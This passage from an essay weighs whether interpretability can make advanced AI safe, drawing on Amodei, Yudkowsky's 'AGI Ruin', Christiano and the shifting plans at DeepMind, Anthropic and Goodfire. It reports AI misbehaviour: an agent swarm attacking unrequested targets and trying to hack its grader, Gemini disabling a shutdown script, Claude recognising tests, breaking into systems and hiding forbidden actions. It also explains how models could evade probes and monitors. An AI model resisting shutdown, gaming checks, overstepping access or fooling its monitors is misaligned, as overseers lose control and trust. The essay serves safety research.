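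So an audit can greatly reduce ordinary mistakes and still leave the worst kind as a larger share of those that remain. Optimists have to answer that the tools will be hard to fool because they read the model's state directly rather than relying on its self-reports.

### Why a model behaves well

A model might behave well because it has good values, or because it detects that people are watching. Tests may not reveal which, since both kinds of model pass them. Amodei compares talking to a model to test it for deceit with asking someone whether they are a terrorist. You may learn something from how they answer, but the method is obviously unreliable.

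Looking inside models is promising because it could reveal differences that behavioural tests miss. If two models would act differently on the same input in some untested situation, they must differ in their parameters or in how they use them, even if they behave identically in every test. But people might not recognise the difference. The computation that would lead to betrayal might be inactive during the test, or people might mislabel it as something harmless, such as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator".

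In 2025 Amodei said that he had seen no solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in real-world use, partly because nobody could catch the models thinking deceitful thoughts. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments for such behaviour compelling and with those who found them laughable. He expected interpretability to be the most likely way of finding conclusive evidence, if any existed.

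The following year, Amodei was alarmed by how AI systems behaved. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The incident also bears on Christiano's optimism in 2019, when he guessed that a failure to align AI would make the future 10 per cent worse in expectation, and told AI Impacts that he had made the number up. He said he would learn more from seeing whether AIs did "crazy-ish stuff" in new situations, and whether any behaved nicely in order to betray people later despite modest efforts to prevent it. The swarm is an example of "crazy-ish stuff", so his 2019 optimism is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

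Reading a model's internals could also help people find the causes of failures that involve no deceit. Amodei imagines developers working as doctors do, scanning a model to diagnose a problem, treating it, and scanning again to see whether the treatment is working. At present people discover "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, only by trying them. If people could see what jailbreaks have in common inside the model, they might be able to block all of them systematically, which would be a reply to Yudkowsky's complaint about whack-a-mole. Amodei admits that practice falls short of these hopes, and that even someone who knew every concept and circuit in a model would still have to work out how to use that knowledge.

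### Making understanding normal

Karnofsky had asked in 2013 how interested developers would be in transparency by default, and Olah wanted to change that default. According to Hubinger, Olah thought machine learning researchers mostly made progress by trial and error, competing for the best score on standard tests without much concern for why their methods worked. He wanted them to design models deliberately, using interpretability tools to find out why a model worked and how to improve it.

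Part of the benefit would be cultural. If partly understanding a model became normal, the parts that nobody understood would start to look alarming. In the same way, someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not see why a bigger bridge is worrying, but someone who has seen a bridge's structure analysed will notice when nobody has done it.

Academic careers depended on papers that set new records, so Olah founded *Distill*, a journal for work that explained and visualised models. He also thought interpretability would appeal to researchers who could not afford to train the largest models.

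People who understand their models can also make them more powerful, which could bring the danger closer. Olah agreed that this was a real drawback. He thought the outcome depended on whether deliberate design could beat automated methods of designing models. If it could, AI would advance faster, but the field would also shift towards understanding, and he expected alignment to gain more than it lost. If not, AI would advance only slightly faster, and auditing would still be useful.

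Olah's most radical suggestion was to avoid building agents at all. People could train a network to predict some body of data, study the network to learn what it had discovered, and then act on the knowledge themselves. He called this "microscope AI". It goes further than Karnofsky's tool AI, which, like Google Translate, displays an answer for the user to consider. A microscope would let people see all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate, and it would give no answers that they had to trust. But Olah mostly agreed that agents would be more competitive, and he was betting mainly on the other uses of transparency. He thought microscopes might be enough for a while if the leading group of developers was far ahead of the others.

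### Choosing what a model learns

Developers could also use interpretability while training a model. Olah thought people could give feedback on how a model reached its output, much as teachers ask students to show their work so they can mark the method as well as the answer.

Christiano told AI Impacts that transparency might solve a problem with adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. A model might misbehave only when its input contains something that is easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The researchers will never find that input, so they can't train on it. If they could see that the model's behaviour depended on a fact it should not depend on, they could correct the model without finding the input. Christiano thought this approach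 was plausible. By his account, MIRI's researchers said "definitely not", because it did not get at the essence of the problem, and he wanted to know how they had established what the essence was.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more detailed version, which the company calls "intentional design". In its example, a model trains on many texts in which somebody does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate. Goodfire wants the model to learn only the maths.

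To do that, its researchers first need to see what the text would teach. The gradient is the direction in which the model's activations would have to move for it to do better on the text. A sparse autoencoder supplies a dictionary of features, each with its own direction and a label in ordinary language. At every position in the text, the researchers calculate

(activation of the feature) × (feature direction · gradient)

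where the dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two directions agree. The average over the whole text shows how strongly it bears on that feature. The results for the pirate text include features for talking like a pirate, but also some for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So", which have little to do with either lesson.

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the data still rewards talking like a pirate and the model learns another way to represent it. The company says other algorithms work, at least for fairly simple behaviour, and calls the principle behind them "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the gradient). It would eventually like to use a language model with a written constitution to review each piece of training data and decide what the model in training should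 learn from it.

Training of this kind may teach a model to evade the instruments. Suppose developers use a probe to detect false statements and train the model until the probe finds fewer. The model may keep making false statements but represent them in a way that the probe misses. Goodfire's solution is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose internals training can't alter. The model can then improve its score only by changing what it writes. Goodfire found that this reduced hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, and that the method kept working over billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Surprisingly, the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself.

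That is encouraging, but making up a fact doesn't usually involve hiding a plan. A model could still try to evade the probe with sentences that the frozen copy would misread.

Amodei is much more cautious about using interpretability in training. Researchers normally check what a model has learned with a test set, which is a set of examples they never train on. Amodei thinks interpretability should be the test set for alignment. If developers train an important model on the results of an interpretability scan, the scan no longer gives independent evidence about that model. Scanning the model, adjusting the training and scanning again also makes the evidence a little less independent each time, so he advises against doing this too often in a single training run. Goodfire acknowledges this tension and suggests using some interpretability techniques for training and different ones for testing.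 This would work best if the techniques had different blind spots. However, Goodfire says current methods rely heavily on sparse autoencoders and similar ways of breaking activations into directions, so for now they probably share many blind spots.

### Amodei's dates

In 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models. He was prepared to "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would be able to diagnose problems reliably in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, years before interpretability reached that point.

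Besides the forecast of 5 to 10 years, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal covers only "most" problems, and a model that deceives the tools could be among the rest. But Amodei did not think the race was all or nothing, since each advance would let people diagnose more.

To give interpretability a better chance of succeeding in time, he called for more researchers, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China. He hoped the controls would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they would use some of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful AI. He doubted that companies would slow down for safety even within democratic countries, and compared fighting the market to stopping a freight train with your toe.

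By September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown anyway. He now thought that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reports that he wants to use the time for interpretability, which he still compares to a brain scan, as well as for alignment training, testing, and operational matters such as monitoring.

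In November Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends on careful training, on how well people can see its inner workings, and on whether its developers will withhold it if they find signs of trouble, voluntarily or because the law requires it. He still gives transparency a large role, but a scan that finds a problem helps little if the developers release the model anyway.

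## The case that transparency would not be enough

Developers who find a problem and withhold the model still have to build a better one, and a scan may not show them how. Yudkowsky (2022) raised this objection in *AGI ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, would kill everyone. Items 25 to 33 are about transparency.

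By then Yudkowsky was asking for much less than friendly AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, he says he would accept an AI that carried out some enormous, useful task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle. If a textbook arrived from 100 years in the future with all the simple ideas that work, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he argues, they have to get it right on the first try with a system capable of killing them, because if they fail, nobody will be left to try again.

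In item 25, Yudkowsky complains that nobody currently knows what happens inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of a model's attention don't show whether it was planning to kill anyone. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from August 2022, eight DeepMind researchers commented anonymously on each item. Those who commented on this one mostly agreed, though some expected interpretability to improve. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about how much interpretability could achieve, and mostly ignorant of the field. Christiano also thought the problem was hard, and might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had been less confident. Only evidence about real networks can settle that dispute, but several of the other items would still matter if Christiano turned out to be right.

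### Finding a bad goal and installing a good one

In item 26 Yudkowsky argues that transparency would not be enough even if people could achieve it. He supposes that the scan works and people can see that a moderately powerful AI is planning to kill them. He says that knowing this wouldn't let them build a more powerful AI that isn't planning to kill them, and that if DeepMind refused to run its system, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later.

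The reason is in item 17. Training adjusts a system according to its outputs, and nobody has a general method for putting a chosen goal inside the system or verifying that it is there. Interpretability could provide that verification, but detecting a wrong goal would not correct it.

In the footnotes of the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, quotes two researchers on why detecting a dangerous model may not be enough. Rohin Shah of DeepMind doubted that auditing a finished model had "a great story for wins". He argued that a safe model would have been fine without the audit, and that if developers shelved a deadly one, somebody else would destroy the world. Charlie Steiner objected to just training another model after one fails. He argued that, unlike a coin toss, a failed AI project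 will probably fail again unless its developers understand what happened.

The earlier example of an audit ignored Steiner's point, because it took for granted that some training runs would produce good models. Suppose instead that nobody knows whether the training method can work at all. There is an even chance that it produces 20 good models in every 100 and an even chance that it produces none. In both cases 2 in 100 are deceptive and pass the audit, which catches all the other bad ones. Before anyone runs an audit, the chance of a good model is still 10 per cent. But if the audit rejects ten models in a row, the probability that the method works is

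0.78¹⁰ / (0.78¹⁰ + 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 0.09

and the chance that the next model is good falls to a little under 2 per cent. If the next model passes, it is slightly more likely to be deceptive than good.

Several of the DeepMind researchers accepted Yudkowsky's statement but disputed what follows from it. One hoped that people would use interpretability to supervise training, so that the murderous system never appears. Shah, in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, suggested using interpretability after a failure to find out whether the AI was deceiving people, exploiting a badly specified task, or just missing a relevant fact. These problems need different fixes, so a diagnosis would make the next attempt less dependent on luck.

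The most direct reply is that people could find the part of the network that represents its goal and put a better goal there, which researchers call "retargeting the search". This would supply the connection that Steinhardt found missing in 2013 between an AI's concept of what people want and its actions. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* criticizes most uses of interpretability but calls this one promising because it wouldn't require reverse-engineering the whole model. Its encouraging example is a network that solves mazes, which is much simpler than a system that makes plans about humanity.

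Retargeting works only if the network stores its goal somewhere identifiable and contains a good replacement. Steiner pointed out that several parts of a model might look like its "model of human preferences" and score about equally well on a small test, but behave differently in new situations. He thought interpretability could help tell them apart. If retargeting worked on powerful systems, Yudkowsky's objection would fail, because people could use the tools that revealed the bad goal to change it.

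### Training against the detector

Developers who can detect a bad thought will be tempted to train it away. In item 27 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky warns that training against any detector of bad thoughts, such as a probe, partly selects for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers can't use the detector to tell which of the two they are getting. On this argument, developers could achieve transparency and then lose it by using it in training.

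In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, one researcher mostly agreed but found the wording misleading, because it suggests that such training certainly produces a deceptive model, when nobody knows which kind it would produce. Another was unsure how much this would matter in practice. The researchers thought the list might call for further work, including an experimental study of how much this happens as systems become more capable.

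Christiano objected more generally that training on the output of interpretability tools is only one way to use them, and that to show a research programme will fail, a critic has to show that no version of it will work, including versions nobody has thought of yet. Goodfire's probe on a frozen copy of the model is an example of researchers changing the details to get around the problem. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was rightly open-minded about the tricks future AI systems might find, but much less open-minded about those future researchers might find. Yudkowsky could answer that researchers need to find their tricks before the first dangerous system is built.

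### Plans that people cannot check

According to item 33, an AI's thoughts are probably so alien that they would not translate well into anything people could understand, even if people could see what its numbers represent. If so, no instrument could make an AI transparent in the sense that matters.

Items 28 to 30 apply even if the translation is good. A powerful AI considers options that people would never think of, and it acts in a world that people only partly understand. If people need the AI because it knows things they don't, they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything its plan would do. Yudkowsky's best illustration comes from a later item about keeping an AI confined. Someone in the 13th century who was shown the complete design of an air conditioner still wouldn't see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses physics they don't know.

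Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. He also thought Yudkowsky was far too confident that AI minds would be alien. AI systems might learn much of how to think by predicting people, and might do science in a way people could recognise. They would also be fast and cheap, so they might transform the world well before they understood much of it better than people do. One DeepMind researcher rejected item 33 because of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.

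The person in the 13th century could at least switch the air conditioner on and feel the air. Engineers check much of their work by trying it out, but nobody can safely try out a plan that might kill everyone. People may not need to foresee every consequence, though, if they can tell what the AI is trying to bring about. One of the DeepMind researchers similarly suggested that people might evaluate an AI's reasoning where they can't evaluate the results directly. So the air conditioner example is a strong argument against relying on readable plans, but a weaker one against relying on readable goals, which Yudkowsky asked for in 2013.

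### Systems that outgrow the scan

Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its alignment would, partly because, as he had argued in 2013, reality corrects beliefs but not goals. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, called the resulting breakdown in alignment the "sharp left turn". He argued in July 2022 that most alignment plans, including those based on interpretability, did not address this hard part of the problem. Even a perfectly accurate scan of a weak system may reveal little about what that system will become.

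*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes a related argument from Hubinger. An AI that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plans for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle, but it might still seize power when the chance came. Until then, it could behave well in front of its overseers simply because it had concluded that this was generally a good way to gain influence. An auditor who looked for a plot during that time would find none.

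Another argument comes from the study of complex systems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a distant year without following it through every orbit, but ecologists can't find out exactly what a forest will do except by waiting to see, because so many of its parts interact. If an AI acting in the world is more like the forest, even detailed knowledge of its circuits, which would take a very long time to acquire, might not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. In that case, people would do better to limit the actions open to it.

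But ecologists can often predict roughly which species a forest will contain without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap. People might likewise learn from an AI's internals whether it is deceptive without being able to predict each of its actions. If a system may be lethal, people would not want to wait and see what it does.

Christiano doubted that there would be a sharp turn from safe systems to dangerous ones, because he expected developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually increased. Shah took a similar view when Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025. He acknowledged some risk when AI systems first became able to take over, but expected people to see problems coming, and said that they could already work on interpretability by trial and error. If progress is gradual, people can scan each model before building the next, but they would still have to recognise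 any problems the scans revealed.

### Whether cheaper methods do the same jobs

Charbel-Raphaël argued, more practically, that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He complained that it mostly explains discoveries already made by other means. Researchers noticed "grokking" before they looked inside networks to explain it. In grokking, a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. The image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell, but two months later another generator, Imagen, could, and nobody needed interpretability to find that out. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he thought it would most likely have used ordinary prompts. He preferred to attack models with difficult inputs, to build small deceptive models on purpose and study them, and to have models reason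 in plain English.

He was most confident in his criticism of "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. Similarly, a list of features does not distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. On this argument, people could understand a model's individual features and still not know its goals.

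Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, commented that reverse-engineering a network from the bottom up would have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He estimated that an explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if it was 1,000 times shorter than the model. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than three working years to read it. He acknowledged that people might not have to write out the whole explanation, as long as they could query it. He thought it was clearer how methods that start from the model's high-level behaviour could be useful.

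Richard Ngo, who also works on alignment, thought Charbel-Raphaël was reasoning about research in the wrong way. He argued that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by listing its practical uses, and that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Ngo saw interpretability as the most promising way to understand how deep learning works, and thought systems could not be safe by design without that understanding. Shah hoped interpretability would provide new abilities that other alignment methods could use. For example, when two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments.

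About a year and a half later, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his own essay. He still couldn't name a technique from mechanistic interpretability that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. But he now thought it was a little too strong to say that auditing for deception was "out of reach", and sparse autoencoders had worked much better than he expected. He had also warned that publishing interpretability research could speed up AI, citing Soares, who encouraged researchers to keep significant findings to themselves, but he now thought he had been wrong about most of this. He had doubted that people could learn anything new about the world by looking inside a network, and he conceded that a 2023 study had since extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to strong players.

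His comparison between methods helps people decide what to work on, but it depends on how much effort interpretability takes and how well it works at present. If transparency turned out to be easy, interpretability might become one of the low-effort methods. He also remarked that people fully understand atomic bombs and are still in danger from them. That is true, but much of the danger comes from the bombs' owners. Karnofsky raised a similar danger in 2013 when he answered that the wrong person might get hold of a transparent machine, and solving alignment wouldn't remove that danger either.

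### A warning that nobody could dispute

When Yudkowsky wrote that a rival would destroy the world two years later, he assumed that one company's discovery would not change what the others did. A researcher quoted in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* thought he underrated the effect of such a discovery. If interpretability showed conclusively that an existing prototype was trying to kill people, this would "massively" change the situation, because AI researchers, companies and the wider world would talk about the risk very differently. Christiano also listed convincing demonstrations of the danger as one way aligned AI systems could reduce it. Such evidence would be enough if it led developers and governments to stop until somebody learned how to repair the prototype.

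That depends on the evidence being conclusive, and evidence from inside a network needs a lot of interpretation. Companies with a lot of money at stake could dispute that interpretation. Charbel-Raphaël once suggested that monitoring models for deception would be a clear win for people trying to coordinate on AI. He had changed his mind by his later review, because he thought a few examples of deception would be too messy for policymakers to act on. Christiano wasn't counting on a sensible response either. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about 50 per cent, and the COVID pandemic lowered his estimate.

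The swarm of AI agents that alarmed Amodei in 2026 gives both sides a little support. The warning seems to have helped move him, the head of a leading AI company, towards a slowdown, but it came from the agents' behavior, and nobody had to look inside them to notice it.

### What Yudkowsky granted in 2013

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that knowing what went on inside the matrices would, at least in the case he described, only let people die "with more dignity". He was mostly making explicit a condition that his 2013 remark had left unstated, rather than changing his mind, since that remark never implied that transparency would be enough.

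He also meant different things by transparency in 2013 and 2022. In 2013 he was imagining an AI with naturally readable concepts and a few legible goals. People who could build such a system would probably also find it easier to give it the right goals. In 2022 he was writing about a system that is still a mass of inscrutable numbers, some of which people have managed to interpret. Interpreting them doesn't make the system any easier to build correctly.

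He did become more pessimistic about how well people understood neural networks. In 2013 he thought the newer networks were less mysterious than the old ones, but in 2022 he wrote that nobody knew what GPT-3, then a well-known language model, was thinking. But being able to read neurons would not by itself answer his arguments about installing goals or checking plans, which may be why Cammarata's claim had so little effect on his views.

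In item 31 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky still gives his original reason for caring about internals, which is that people can't rely on an AI's behaviour to reveal what it is trying to hide. But his textbook from the future allows for alignment to be easier for reasons unrelated to reading internals. His example of a simple idea that works is the one-neuron network's rule of turning negative sums into zero. For decades most researchers used a more complicated function that worked much worse. If alignment has a trick that simple, it could be easy even if networks stay just as hard to read. Transparency would then be only "one possible way" for the problem to be easier, as Yudkowsky first put it.

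## The case for partial understanding in the time available

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about what people could do if they could read an AI's internals, but many interpretability researchers no longer expect to learn to read them fully in time. Neel Nanda helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability and runs Google DeepMind's team working on it. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. He still works in the field because he thinks a partial understanding of today's models can do a lot for safety.

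The value of partial understanding depends on how many chances people get. Suppose a monitor reads a model's activations and detects 30 per cent of its attempts at sabotage. If the model makes one attempt, the monitor will probably miss it. If the model makes ten, and the monitor's misses are independent of each other, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. So a mediocre monitor is very useful if people can survive the first few failures, but not much use if, as Yudkowsky expects, they can't. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a monitor that can't detect a particular kind of sabotage will miss every attempt of that kind.

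### Google DeepMind's change of course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced that over the past year they had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. They write that they were disappointed by how little progress such work, including their own, had made. They report several real successes, such as finding out what a model learned during further training, but say that all of them came from a very incomplete understanding of the model.

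Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles to a complete understanding of a model. One is superposition, especially when a model spreads a concept over several layers. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to untangle superposition, reproduce a model's activations only roughly, and the error shows no sign of going away. Experiments are also harder to interpret than they look. When researchers switch off part of a network to learn its function, other parts may compensate, so the network behaves much as before and the experiment reveals little. Some people build networks that are easier to understand from the start, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most powerful models.

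Meanwhile, researchers have more to explain. They used to study how a model got from one piece of text to the next word. A modern model may write thousands of words of reasoning, choose each one partly at random, reread what it has written, and call other programs along the way. Someone who fully understood one step of this process would still have most of it left to explain.

Newer models make partial understanding more valuable because they behave in ways that safety researchers could once only argue about. They cheat on tasks, detect when people are testing them, and show hints of scheming. Researchers have also become better at planting a hidden goal in a model, which lets them check a method against a known answer.

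The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it especially values work that would be useful within two to five years because it thinks AGI is likely enough by then. It would favour quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long projects mostly consist of shorter steps. It accepts that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time and money. It calls its approach one bet among several, and thinks the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good elsewhere.

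### Progress measured by tasks

The team attributes part of its disappointment to how it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced activations while using few features at a time. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered or how small it needed to be. The researchers learned much more when they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks against simpler methods, which often did better.

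Researchers now start from a goal they think people must achieve for AGI to go well, which they call a North Star. They can rarely work on it directly, because it concerns models that don't exist yet, so they choose a "proxy task" that they can try on a current model and that would make failure obvious. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star. A lie detector, for example, might get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now", but be useless against a model that lies more carefully. Researchers therefore have to keep checking the task as well as their results on it.

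In their main example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that corresponded to noticing a test. When the team subtracted that direction while the model ran, a technique known as steering, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

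In DeepMind's terms, the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them, and the proxy task is to stop a model that already acts this way. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than simple subtraction, and nobody had to work out how Sonnet recognised a test. The hard part is making sure that the subtraction removes Sonnet's awareness of being tested and doesn't itself cause the misbehaviour.

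Another task was to stop a model from learning an unwanted cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data. Developers would want this if a very capable model could always find hints that it was in training and they couldn't remove those hints. The researchers first tried deleting the unwanted directions from the gradient, which failed, as it did in Goodfire's pirate example. They then deleted those directions from the model's activations during training, which worked.

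Nanda and colleagues also want researchers to try the easiest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after they had asked it not to resist. They read the reasoning it had written, and the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

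Charbel-Raphaël could fairly cite this as another case where a method that took little effort was enough. The team more or less agrees, and says it no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying it from outside. But the method worked because Gemini's confusion was visible in the text it produced.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team had mainly focused on a long-term plan to understand networks fully, by breaking them down into readable components and explaining how the components interact. Over the past year it had moved substantially towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This was arguably more significant than DeepMind's announcement, because Olah,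 who co-founded Anthropic, had hoped for something close to the old plan in 2019.

Lindsey emphasises the need for interpretability, whereas DeepMind's team had written a good deal about disappointment. Claude and other AI systems had broken into real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After an incident like that, people want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. His team also expects monitors that read only a model's words to catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it out, so it wants to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations.

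Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer Dan Balsam, describes how a Goodfire researcher found the cause of one mistake. Asked whether someone who has had four drinks should drive everyone home when the others have had eight, language models reliably say yes. The researcher traced this to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks. Turning it up corrected the answer and disturbed nothing else. Balsam nevertheless calls steering of this kind "cheating". It proves that the neuron matters, but he wants a model in which the neuron fires properly to begin with, and nobody has a general way to produce one. He compares a network to badly organised old software that people have become good at reading but still can't rewrite. His point is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that finding a fault doesn't tell anyone how to build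 a system without it.

Anthropic's team still does some long-term basic science. It studies how models think, at several levels of abstraction and not only that of small components, and how they generalise from training to new situations. The team hopes this will help it anticipate how future training will affect a model's alignment. If it does, that would partly answer Soares's argument about the sharp left turn.

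The new priorities suit Amodei's goal for 2027 better than the old ones, since a company can detect most problems in a model without fully understanding it. But they make full understanding less likely soon, because two of the best-equipped teams have stopped making it their top priority.

### The danger of stopping too early

In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's reasoning. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thought that choosing projects by their expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from curiosity. He also worried that much of the field had stopped trying to solve alignment, and that the next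 generation might give up on solving it before learning what that meant.

One commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Another asked whether curiosity was to blame for humanity's predicament, since curious people had long driven AI forward.

The DeepMind team had expected Ngo's objection and partly accepted it. It agrees that the most important insights may come from research with no set aim and that some of the field should do it, though the team's members disagree about how much. But it thinks too many researchers already choose this kind of research because they enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then stopping to look for a task that would show whether the idea is any good. Researchers who see signs of progress can carry on. I would add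 that Ngo's examples leave out time pressure. Newton had no deadline, so the time he took did not make mechanics less useful.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a narrower criticism.

One critic argues that researchers who look inside models have to do a lot of extra work, and then compete with simple methods that don't require it. The research that survives is whatever beat the simple methods, which may not be the research that taught anyone anything. Nanda and colleagues would answer that a task can itself test understanding, as when one group plants a hidden goal in a model and another has to find it. Such tests work for questions somebody has thought to ask, but a complete account of a model was supposed to cover the others too.

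Cammarata's work is the best reason to think the field stopped too early. He was pessimistic when he left interpretability research at OpenAI, but he now argues that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition, the first obstacle on DeepMind's list. Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes his prediction that the ambitious version of interpretability research will succeed in time for when it matters most, and perhaps soon. Even if he is right about superposition, the other obstacles remain, including networks that compensate for damage and models that reason at length and use tools. Anthropic published its update some weeks after his claim and did not return to its old plan.

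Opinion in this field changes quickly. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes excitement and tens of millions of dollars after a breakthrough in 2023, confusion and misery by 2024 and 2025, and excitement again in 2026. It therefore seems unwise for everyone to change direction at once.

### Whether developers wanted transparency

Karnofsky's second question in 2013 was how interested developers would be in transparency by default. Yudkowsky expected them to find a method that worked, try to see inside it, give up when that proved hard, and use it anyway.

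Amodei wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand their own AI systems, and that they are right to be. Companies have kept releasing models anyway. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it found was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning it found harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

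But developers did not simply give up. According to Wiblin, mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In 2013 Amodei had asked how much more emphasis on transparency a good outcome would take. The number of researchers has probably grown by more than ten times, and Nanda still sees no path to deep and reliable understanding. (The models grew enormously over the same years, and so did the rest of the industry, so the share of effort that goes into understanding them has risen by much less.)

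Investors are also interested. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, less than a year after its previous round. The company presents interpretability both as a safety measure and as a way to make discoveries and design better models. It had found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the inside of a model trained on biological data. Such uses give developers much the same incentive that Yudkowsky expected them to have if transparency were easy enough.

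Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, compares today's AI to steam engines before thermodynamics. The comparison is apt, but it isn't very reassuring about the time available. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824, more than a century later.

OpenAI's recent behaviour also fits Yudkowsky's idea that interest depends on difficulty. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Zvi Mowshowitz,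 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, because of debugging. He was wrong about that, since developers got language models to work without much understanding of their internals. But debugging is now a large part of why they want to look inside. Balsam says that safeguards based on probes are already standard practice at the leading companies. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is consistent with the kind of work Lindsey describes. Developers evidently want transparency when it is easy to get or fixes a problem they already have. So far, none of the leading companies has waited to understand a model before releasing it.

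### AI agents as interpretability researchers

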